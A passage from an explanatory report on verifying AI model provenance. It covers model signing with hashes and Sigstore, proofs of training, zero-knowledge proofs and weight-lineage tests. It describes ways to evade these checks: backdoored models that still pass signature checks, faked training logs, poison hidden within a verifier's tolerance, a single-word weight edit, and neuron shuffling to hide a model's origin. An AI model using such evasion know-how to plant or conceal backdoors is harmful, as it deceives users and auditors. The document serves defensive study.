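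The effect is also small, which fits a side effect better than a deliberate switch. SilentCall's agents misbehaved on nearly every triggered request and almost never otherwise, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code fairly often in both conditions. Ordinary models also write vulnerable code, as the original Llama-3.1-8B did in Egashira and colleagues' tests. However, an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might choose a small effect, so its size doesn't rule out a deliberate switch. Training examples that paired these subjects with insecure code would be much stronger evidence, but DeepSeek has not published its training data.

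## What does a hash or signature on a model prove?

A hash can prove that a user's files are identical to files that somebody hashed earlier. A signature also shows that the holder of a particular key or account approved those files, but it helps only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Neither shows how a developer trained the model or how the model behaves.

### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. It reads the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running value, which is the hash once the last block is processed. If one bit of the file changes, the running value changes at that point and the mixing spreads the difference, so about half of the hash's bits change. There are 2<sup>256</sup> (about 10<sup>77</sup>) possible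 hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash.

The user still needs the right hash to compare with. If the model's own page lists it, an attacker who takes over the account can replace both the file and the hash, and the comparison will succeed. A hash on the page can therefore reveal a damaged download, but it can't reveal a file replaced this way. For that, the user needs a hash from a place the attacker doesn't control, such as the developer's own website or a record made before the takeover.

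Digital signatures reduce the work of getting a separate hash to every user for every release. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a matching public key. It uses the private key to make a signature for a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against that data. Nobody without the private key can make a signature for altered data that passes this check. The publisher can therefore put the signature on the same page as the model, as long as users get the public key some other way. They need to do that only once, because the same key works for later releases.

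### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the reasons behind it. Signing and checking a model involves five steps:

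1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files into portions and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of the files with the hash of each. The layout is fixed, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest. This single signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template together.
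4. It packs the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into one file, called a bundle. The publisher uploads the bundle next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. After the download, the user's verifier checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for the check to fail.

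Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing and verification on a copy of Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The signed copy passed verification, but failed with the error "Signature mismatch" after its configuration file was deleted. According to Red Hat, the format does not sign each file separately because somebody could then combine genuine files from different versions, and every file would pass even though the publisher never released that combination.

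A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights or packaged programs but not the templates and surrounding code, which people often edit later. The paper's attack used these unsigned parts. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs.

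Hashing a large model can add very little time if it is done during the download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed SHA-256 on downloads of 14 and 140 gigabytes, roughly the sizes of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time. Reading the files again afterward to hash them added 7% for the smaller download and 53% for the larger one. Kliukovkin did not measure the additional time needed to check the signature, but that time does not grow with the size of the model.

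### Sigstore and long-lived keys

A publisher that signs with its own key may have to keep that key secret for years. If it leaks, whoever obtains it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name, and the publisher may not find out. Users also need a reliable way to get the public key. *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Josefsson, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, calls this a continuous problem for PGP, an older signing system, and suggests that newer tools do worse because their developers have given up on solving it.

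Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with an account login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for models. The publisher logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google, and the signing tool creates a pair of keys for this one signature. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that account. The certificate expires quickly, typically after ten minutes. The tool signs the manifest and records the event in a public log, after which it no longer needs the private key. An automated training program can sign in the same way with its own identity.

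The user can still check the signature years later. The bundle contains the certificate and a proof that the signing is recorded in the log, and the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

The log's operator cannot change old entries without being detected. The log hashes entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until one top hash remains. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the top hash, and outside monitors who had kept an earlier top hash would notice. In a log with a billion entries, about 30 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in the log.

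The log lets a publisher see every signature made in its name. If a dishonest employee signs a model as the company, or somebody steals the company's login and uses it to sign one, the log will contain an entry that the company cannot explain, but somebody has to look for it. Sigstore relies on one central log, which Josefsson does not consider a major problem because others can monitor it.

The log also doesn't record which site distributed a file, only who signed it, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. This is convenient when a company downloads a model from a mirror, since the original signature still works. But the company cannot use the signature to check whether the file came from the site it intended to use.

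Kliukovkin expects closed networks to use long-lived keys, because Sigstore's method depends on public services that those networks cannot reach. The OpenSSF format accepts signatures made either way.

### A flipped bit, a lookalike and a poisoned model

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and gives users a verification command that names the expected account, Granite.Preview@ibm.com. If a faulty disk or an attacker on a mirror site flips one bit in the weights, the file's hash no longer matches the signed manifest, and verification fails. If the attacker also edits the manifest to match, IBM's signature on it becomes invalid, and verification still fails. A failed check does not show whether the file was attacked or damaged, but the user should not run the model in either case.

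Suppose an attacker uploads a harmful model under an account name that looks like IBM's and signs it with an ordinary email account. The signature is genuine, the files match the manifest, and the public log contains the event. If the user copies the verification command from the attacker's page, the command will contain the attacker's email address and verification will succeed. It will fail only if the user enters the address that IBM uses. Red Hat's demonstration has readers download IBM's model and sign it with their own accounts, which shows that a valid signature does not prove IBM signed a model unless the user also checks the signer's address.

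The user therefore has to decide which identity to trust before looking at the signature. CoSAI puts this check before any comparison of files and advises organizations to write their trusted identities into a policy that software enforces. Someone new to a publisher still has to find the right identity, just as they would have to find the right hash, but only once per publisher.

A model that was poisoned before its publisher signed it passes every hash and signature check, because the manifest lists the hashes of the backdoored weights. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends so that any change an insider makes between training and publication can be detected, but an early signature would not expose poison in the training data. CoSAI also says that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

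### Quantized copies have no link to the original signature

The original developer's signature does not cover a quantized copy, because the copy's hash is not in the signed manifest. If the converter includes the developer's original signature bundle, verification fails even when the copy has not been tampered with. The converter can sign the copy to show where it came from, but a dishonest converter can also produce a valid signature for a backdoored copy (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

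A user could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. To see whether this is possible in practice, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained GGUF files. For 148 of those, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available. Some conversions use calibration data, which are measurements of which weights matter most, to decide how to round. None of the 198 documented the computer setup in enough detail for an exact rebuild. Nineteen named the version of llama.cpp, the conversion program.

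The setup matters because different builds of the same program can round differently. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, some builds round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This small difference can change the step size the program uses to round a block of weights, which changes the stored weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model with the same program and get files with different hashes.

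Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by bartowski, who also made the popular copy of QwQ-32B. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. After they controlled how llama.cpp rounded numbers and copied the precision of each block of weights from the published files, they could reproduce seven on a computer with an x86 processor, the common type in PCs. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp whose results also depended on the processor's instruction set, and none of the six setups they tried matched it. In a separate test, they could not recreate the calibration data for one model, even from the same text, so publishers would have to supply that file.

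Under one proposal, whoever converts a model would sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, so that others can repeat it and publish the result. In most tests, one compiler setting removed the differences between the two types of computer. The setting's effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not made that setting the default.

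Accepting any copy that differs only slightly from a rebuild is risky. Liu and Tsai altered the weights for a single word so slightly that their statistical tests could not distinguish the changes from ordinary rounding differences, yet the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact rebuild would have exposed the edit, but it cannot expose a full-precision model that somebody has prepared to misbehave after quantization, as in Egashira and colleagues' attack, because an honest conversion produces the same malicious file.

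### Stolen accounts, revocation and old versions

An attacker who controls the login a publisher uses for Sigstore can get a valid certificate in the publisher's name. Models the attacker signs will then pass every user's signature check, and the best hope of detection is that the publisher notices the entry in Sigstore's log.

Whether a thief with a stolen hub password or token can get a tampered model signed depends on who does the signing. If the publisher signs on its own computers with a separate account, a thief who can only upload files cannot produce the signature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different design, which Google's model hub Kaggle tested. The hub automatically signs every upload in the name of the account that uploaded it. Because publishers have nothing extra to do, far more models would probably be signed, but a thief who can upload as the publisher would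 also get the publisher's signature.

If someone steals a publisher's long-lived signing key, the publisher revokes it by announcing that nobody should trust it any more. This stops users from accepting the thief's signatures only if their verifiers check for the announcement. Revocation also puts the publisher's earlier models in doubt, unless a reliable timestamp shows that the publisher signed them before the theft.

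With Sigstore, the certificate expires within minutes, so there is usually nothing left to revoke, but the thief's signature remains valid for the same reason that legitimate old signatures do. The publisher has to tell users which models to reject, and the users' software has to check a list of rejected hashes. The same is true when a publisher discovers a backdoor in a model it signed itself.

An attacker can also do harm without forging a signature. Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, an open-source system that runs models on clusters of servers, considers an attacker who controls the storage from which KServe downloads a model. The attacker could replace the current model with an older version that has a known flaw, or with a different model by the same publisher. Either would pass the signature check because the publisher did sign it. To prevent this, the user's policy has to state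 the expected model and version as well as the signer. Pinning an exact hash is stricter. Kliukovkin says there is not yet a solution for how a verifier should know which version is the newest.

The simplest attack is to alter the model and delete its signature, which works if the verifier only warns about missing signatures. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that KServe refuse to start a model whenever the signature is missing, the check fails or the verifier crashes. Anyone who can delete the signature can then keep the model from starting, but for a company that worries about tampering, that is better than running a model that an attacker has replaced.

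### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of large-scale signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog, NGC, since March 2025, and the catalog marks these models with a "Signed" badge. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF writes that it "integrated" signing into Kaggle, but it describes the work in the same case study as an experiment and a prototype, so this is not evidence that Kaggle users routinely sign models.

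Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with GPG, which uses long-lived PGP keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of the hub's models. Nobody appears to have published a figure for the newer OpenSSF format, or for the share of popular models with any signature in late 2026. Liu and Tsai surveyed popular GGUF files for what an exact rebuild would need, but did not count signatures.

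Users mostly have to check signatures manually. NVIDIA's customers install a separate tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. IBM's users also run a separate command after the download. NVIDIA's instructions fetch the certificate from NGC's own servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

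Some automatic checks exist for companies that run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. Kliukovkin reports that a Red Hat product includes a component that verifies a model before the program using it starts, but only for programs an administrator has marked. KServe had no such check in July 2026, and Kliukovkin's proposal to add one was still under review. No published survey seems to cover whether the download tools most individuals use, such as those of Hugging Face and Ollama, verify publishers' signatures by default.

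CoSAI suggests that organizations introduce signing in three stages:

- Basic integrity: the publisher signs the finished files, which ties them to its identity.
- Chaining: each signature also refers to the models and other components from which the publisher made this one. A quantized copy's signature could then name the exact original.
- Structured attestations: the publisher signs detailed statements about training, test results or legal compliance, and users' software accepts or rejects models according to these statements.

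NVIDIA's and IBM's signatures belong to the first stage. The second stage would let an investigator trace which model the converter of a quantized copy claimed to have used, but users would need to rebuild the copy exactly to confirm that claim. The third stage depends on whether a developer can prove statements about training at all.

### Is signing worth it?

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that publishers should start signing now because attacks on model hubs are already happening and most are hard to prevent. For example, nobody can stop people from imitating a well-known company or leaking their own tokens. Signatures and a public log make tampering easier to detect, because users can confirm that they have the same version as everyone else and publishers can spot releases they never made. The tools already exist, and a hub could sign and check models during upload with little work for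 publishers. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, add that signatures need to be checked every time a model is used, including when somebody builds a new model from it.

One objection is that signatures can create false confidence, because a "Signed" badge looks like a safety rating even though a backdoored model can have one. Some promotional material encourages this reading. NVIDIA's diagram ends with the model "trusted" if verification succeeds, and CoSAI states that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. CoSAI's claim is true only for users who check the signature, require the right signer and refuse unsigned files.

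Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, who developed the method, describe signing more modestly in the slides for their paper *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, calling it "a first step" that provides "a basic notion of integrity". Signing is still worthwhile even though it cannot detect backdoors, because an unsigned model gives the user no better evidence about its behavior and less about its origin.

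That answer is weaker for badges, because few people who see one will have read the paper. Hubs could reduce the confusion by showing who signed a model and what the signature covers. For instance, NVIDIA's catalog displays the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed the copy, so a customer can confirm that NVIDIA published it, but not that its weights are the ones Meta released.

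## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer can prove some facts about how a model was trained. With the records that are easiest to produce, readers have to trust whatever the developer wrote. The strongest proofs require very little trust, but they make each training step take about a thousand times as long. A middle option is to have an auditor rerun parts of the training, which exposes large lies much more reliably than small ones. There is no well-documented case of a developer proving the complete training of a large language model to outsiders.

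### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card, the description a developer publishes with a model, usually covers intended uses, test results and a few lines about the training data. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general, unverifiable claims about their data, especially for the later stages of training.

An AI bill of materials records similar information in a form that software can read. It lists what went into the model, such as datasets, the base model, software and licenses. It is often written in SPDX or CycloneDX, two formats first designed for ordinary software. A company can search these lists for every model that depends on a faulty dataset. The list usually includes hashes of the model's files, which anyone can check, but the entries about training are only the developer's claims. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI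 Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) notes that the two formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification.

Sharif proposed a stricter, signed record to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The proposal was one company's draft and expired in October 2026. The table shows the main fields of the draft's fictional sample record and who could check them.

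| Field | Sample value | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Root hash of the documents | A SHA-256 value | Someone who has every document |
| Size | 15 million documents, 1.2 trillion tokens | Someone who has every document |
| All documents licensed | True | Someone who has the documents and can trace their owners |
| Screening for poison | Outlier detection, no documents flagged | Someone who can repeat the screening |
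| Signature | A value made with the issuer's key | Anyone who has the issuer's public key |

A person who has only the model can check the signature and nothing else. A signature on the sample's numbers would be valid even though they imply an average document of 80,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, which would be very strange for text collected from the web.

The root hash works like the top hash of Sigstore's log. It lets the developer prove that a particular document is among the 15 million by revealing about 24 hashes and none of the other documents. This could settle a copyright dispute, but it does not prove that the developer trained on the listed documents or that it used no others.

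### Signed records of the training process

Software developers already sign records of how they built a program. The SLSA framework sets requirements for these records, and in-toto is a format for writing and signing them. A similar record for a model would list the training program, its settings, and the hashes of the datasets, base model and finished weights.

In CoSAI's general form, the claim is that somebody produced model X by following process P with inputs I, "as attested by identity A". The value of the record depends mostly on who A is. If the developer signs it, the record is a more precise model card. SLSA's stricter levels require the build service to sign, so a dishonest employee cannot write a false record without also compromising the service. A cloud company could do the same for a model trained on its machines, and users would then rely on the company's honesty and on what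 it could observe.

CoSAI says that users can stop trusting a signer who makes false statements. This puts pressure on a company with a reputation to lose, but does little against a throwaway account. A false statement about training data may also never be discovered, because a backdoor can stay hidden for years. A signature on a test score shows only who claimed the score, so CoSAI goes too far when it says that a signed score can assure users of a model's performance.

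### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes the program and the low-level software beneath it, then signs the hashes with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the published training program. If that program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it writes, the signed statement can connect a particular dataset to a particular model.

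The hardware measures only bytes, so its measurements cannot show where the data came from, whether someone poisoned it earlier, or whether the training program contains a mistake. If the run starts from an existing base model, the hardware can record that model's hash but not how its developer trained it.

The verifier must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the isolated area. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which AI programs inside trusted hardware were still exposed to attacks through the processor's internal behavior or the host machine.

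How much trusted hardware slows training is less clear than the principle behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calls trusted hardware fast but measures only the overhead of cryptographic proofs. Even a measurement on one GPU would not show the slowdown for a large model, because training on many GPUs requires them to exchange data at every step. Protected GPUs have to encrypt whatever leaves the chip, so the slowdown probably grows with the amount of communication.

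### Proof-of-learning

An auditor who does not want to rely on a signer or a chip can repeat some of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. The trainer picks random initial weights, or starts from a model that has its own valid proof.
2. During training, the trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also records which examples it used between checkpoints, in what order, and the settings needed to repeat each update.
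3. The trainer gives this log to a verifier, who chooses some of the segments between checkpoints.
4. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and repeats the recorded updates on the recorded examples.
5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the trainer's next checkpoint and rejects the log if they are too far apart.

Rounding differences between processors mean that the weights will rarely match exactly, so the verifier needs a tolerance *ε*. In one version of the test, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adopted from earlier work, the verifier reruns the segment from checkpoint *W*<sub>0</sub> and gets weights *V*, while the trainer reported *W*<sub>1</sub>. The segment passes if

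‖*V* − *W*<sub>1</sub>‖ / ½(‖*V* − *W*<sub>0</sub>‖ + ‖*W*<sub>1</sub> − *W*<sub>0</sub>‖) < *ε*.

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that training moved the weights. If the segment moved the weights by about 10 units and the two results lie 0.2 apart, the error is 2%.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle who owns a stolen model and to check machines hired to do part of a training run. In both cases the cheater wants to avoid work. Jia and colleagues argued that working backward from finished weights to a plausible log takes at least as much computation as honest training, so cheating would save no work.

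### How to fake a training log

Several papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), undermined this argument by attacking the scheme. Choi and colleagues describe two kinds of attack. In the first, the cheater chooses initial weights that look random but are close to those of the finished model. In the second, the cheater adds slight noise to the training examples, or rearranges them, so that ordinary updates lead toward the weights it wants. The verifier repeats the updates, gets the reported weights and finds nothing wrong.

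An attacker can also exploit the tolerance. Su and colleagues simulated a trainer that adds a small push toward a chosen wrong answer to each update, as large as the verifier's check allows. They chose targets on which the model was already nearly undecided, which made the attack easier. When the verifier checked the distance between weights and had a checkpoint for every step, no attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded. With 400 steps between checkpoints, 31% succeeded, and with 2,000 steps all of them did. Honest reruns drift further apart over longer segments, so the verifier has to allow larger differences, which the attacker can exploit.

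Saving a checkpoint after every training step is impractical because it takes too much storage. Su and colleagues calculated that a million steps would take 90.6 tebibytes, even though they were training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

The OVIG method compares gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight. It checks the whole distribution of differences, so a large deviation in a few weights does not disappear in an average. Its limits are three times those found by running honest training on ten types of GPU. No attack succeeded in the tests, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, and checking 5% of the segments added 14.3% to the computation. OVIG does not cover tampering with the optimizer's internal state. It also assumes that the model's owner chose the data and hired someone else to train on it, so it protects the owner but is not enough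 for a downloader who distrusts the owner.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. A verifier should be able to confirm from the log which data produced the weights, even if the trainer is willing to use more computing power to cheat than honest training would take. This goal suits backdoors better, since an attacker planting one is not trying to save computing power.

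In one protocol, the trainer commits to a random seed before training. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so the trainer cannot search for convenient ones. The protocol also includes a test that requires little enough computation to run on every segment of training. The test works because a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it has not.

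For each example in the claimed training data, the verifier measures how much the model's advantage on it grew between two checkpoints. It does the same for validation examples, which the model never trained on, and finds the value below which the lowest 10% of them fall. Few examples that the model trained on should fall that low. If the trainer secretly skipped a share *κ* of the claimed data, the skipped examples will look like validation examples, so at least *κ* × 10% of the claimed data should fall below the value. If the verifier finds 2% there, for example, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth of the claimed data.

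The verification can take as little as 1.3% of the original training run's computation. But the calculation limits how much data the trainer could have left out, not how much a poisoner could have added. In Su and colleagues' simulation, an attacker who only had to pass a memorization test of this kind succeeded on 86% of targets, the same share as with no check. The simulation used this test alone, whereas Choi and colleagues would combine it with rerunning suspicious segments of training. They describe their methods as heuristics and do not prove that they stop every attack.

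### Making reruns match exactly

If a rerun gave exactly the same weights, the verifier would need no tolerance and could compare hashes. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way to get identical weights on different GPUs. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs and then rounds. When a value lies close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

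The record of rounding decisions gets very large. Su and colleagues estimated that a method of this type needed about 1,150 times as much storage as OVIG and 4.75 times as much additional computation for verification. They made the comparison for their own setup, in which OVIG has the advantage of storing very little.

Other developers prevent the differences by controlling the order in which every processor does its arithmetic. Xia and colleagues describe systems that combine this with several independent providers, who all carry out the same training. If two providers report different results, a referee can find the first step at which they disagree and repeat only that step. The referee halves the range of possible steps with each comparison, so searching a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. The method works as long as at least one provider is honest. However, somebody has to pay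 for the training more than once, and controlling the order of the arithmetic can slow it down.

### What random checks can catch

Exact or not, reruns cost too much for a verifier to repeat everything, so the outcome depends on chance. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

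| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These are upper limits because they assume the verifier recognizes a false segment when rerunning it. A hundred checks would almost certainly catch a trainer who skipped a tenth of the work, but a trainer hiding poison needs to falsify much less.

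Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, totaling 420,000 tokens, to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the trainer split that run into 10,000 segments, each would hold 26 million tokens, so all the poison could fit in one segment. Checking 100 random segments would find it about 1% of the time, although packing the documents together might weaken the backdoor if a lot of clean training followed.

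The trainer could also place one poisoned document in each of 250 segments. A hundred checks would then have a 92% chance of including at least one of those segments. But the undeclared document would make up only 0.0065% of the segment's tokens and might well change the weights by an amount within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples.

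OVIG checks only some segments, so it requires the trainer to pay a deposit, which is lost if a check fails. In Su and colleagues' example, the verifiers check 25 of 500 segments, so a single false one escapes detection 95% of the time. The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable despite those odds. That amount can be calculated for a provider that wants to save on electricity, but this is much harder when nobody knows what a backdoor in a popular model is worth to the person planting it.

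### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The developer first publishes commitments, which are short values that bind it to particular data and weights. It then writes the training step as a very large set of equations. The verifier sends random challenges, which a developer who had cheated anywhere in the calculation would almost certainly fail. The guarantee depends only on the mathematics and the software that implements it, so the verifier doesn't have to sample segments or trust a chip.

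Training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it runs for a long time, it involves randomness, and each step depends on the ones before (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an early system, needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier.

The largest documented proofs of training cover single steps of fine-tuning. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, where the developer trains a small adapter and leaves the base model fixed. Xia and colleagues, whose third author also worked on zkLoRA, put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step on one data-center GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the higher figure, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, which normally takes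 about 40 minutes, would take 29 days. If the same factor applied to pretraining, a month of training would take more than 80 years to prove on the same machines. The factor would probably be higher, since pretraining changes every weight.

Checking these proofs is also slow. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, verification took 14% to 31% as long as proving, which is well over a hundred times as long as running the training step itself. An auditor who is allowed to see the data would do better to rerun the training, so the proofs are useful mainly when the developer refuses to show its data to anyone.

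*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims much better results, with 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and a method that folds all the steps into one certificate, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. This would be the strongest result so far, but it is hard to compare with the others because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

In a system by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the time it takes doesn't depend on the length of the training. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it doesn't show which data the developer used. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the same test without any proof.

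### What fully open models allow

Most of these methods require the developer to give a verifier its data and checkpoints, which commercial developers may not want to do, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out. A verifier doesn't need to request them if the developer has already published them. For example, Choi and colleagues ran their memorization test on the Pythia models, whose developers had released the training data, its order and many checkpoints. They needed only a tenth of the data, and the effect was clearer on the model with 1 billion parameters than on the one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models.

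The same applies to Ai2's models to the extent that the published records are complete. A university group that couldn't afford to repeat the whole run could rerun a few segments, and different groups could choose different ones. Outsiders can't do this for a model like QwQ-32B, because Qwen has not released its training data.

Even a perfect training record does not show that the data were harmless. If a developer unknowingly trains on pages poisoned to plant a backdoor and lists them truthfully, every rerun will reproduce the weights and a zero-knowledge proof of the training will be valid, but the model will still have the backdoor. Once somebody recognizes one of the poisoned pages, developers can use good records to find out which models trained on it. Until then, the page is one entry among millions, and nothing in the record marks it as suspicious.

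## Can the weights themselves show which model they came from?

Weights can usually show which model they came from, provided the tester has both models' weights and the later developer adapted the original instead of training a separate model to imitate it. A fine-tuned or quantized model normally stays too close to its starting weights for coincidence to be a plausible explanation. Lineage tests, which look for this closeness, can fill gaps in the records on model hubs, but they are much less useful for judging whether a derived model is safe.

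### Missing and false records of descent

Hugging Face has a field called base_model where uploaders can name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the hub in March 2026 and found information about the model's family in only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. Some entries are wrong because uploaders copy them from other repositories or edit them carelessly.

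A model's configuration file or description page sometimes names its parent. Using both sources, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found a name for 93.46% of the models in its dataset, but treated these names only as candidates to check. A dishonest distributor can change both files. Hashes cannot link a fine-tuned model to its parent, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes.

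These gaps matter when someone finds a flaw in a base model and users of its descendants need to be warned. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models with public security warnings and found that 136 were listed as parents of other models. Those 136 had 419 declared children, with 22,963 downloads in total, and 43 of the children also carried warnings. Only four of the popular sentiment classifier's 24 children had moved from its unsafe file format to safetensors.

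Nguyen and colleagues traced these families through the base_model field, so they could not count child models whose uploaders left it empty. A child model can avoid its parent's unsafe file format if its developer saves it in another one. A reliable record of descent would help most with backdoors in the weights, which a child model can inherit whatever its file format.

### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers have a cosine similarity close to 0, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. Training changes the numbers, but two models that started separately rarely end up with similar numbers in the same positions. Fine-tuning and quantization make comparatively small changes to existing weights. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B with the original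 and found a similarity of 0.998. The copy's similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003.

This gives users some evidence of a quantized copy's origin, which a signature on the original model cannot provide. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and takes about two minutes. They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented the parents, comparing each with eight possible base models. It identified all 13 true parents and raised no false alarm on the other 107 pairs. A test of that size cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 3%, which would produce many false accusations across a whole hub.

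### An exact test of independence

A similarity score alone does not show how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which holds if the models began from separate random numbers, even if they were trained on identical data.

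The test uses the order of the neurons in a layer. That order is arbitrary, because moving a neuron to another position, along with all its connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Two separately trained models might both develop a neuron that responds to French text, but it would be the 512th neuron in both only by chance. Fine-tuning normally leaves the neuron in the same position as in the parent model.

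Zhu and colleagues first measure the similarity of the two models. They then shuffle the neurons of one model *T* times and measure the similarity after each shuffle. If *m* of the shuffled copies are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled one was, then, ignoring ties,

*p* = (1 + *m*)/(*T* + 1).

If the models are independent, the original order is no better than any shuffled one, and *p* is equally likely to take any of its possible values. A very small *p* is therefore strong evidence of shared ancestry. With 99 shuffles, *p* cannot fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues get smaller values without millions of shuffles by pairing each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, calculating how closely the pairing follows the original order, and combining the results from all layers.

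They tried this on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The *p*-values for all 69 related pairs were tiny, many of them below 10<sup>−307</sup>. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' second version works even if the neurons have been shuffled. In Llama-like models, each neuron multiplies two signals, and anyone who moves the neuron has to move the weights for both. The test pairs up the two models' neurons once by the first signal and again by the second. If one model descends from the other, the two pairings agree.

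This version does not give an exact *p*-value, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its output behaved much like one. It also detected the relationship after the researchers replaced any one of a descendant's 32 neuron layers with a newly trained layer. Neither version shows which model came first or whether the two are parent and child or siblings.

### Comparing answers

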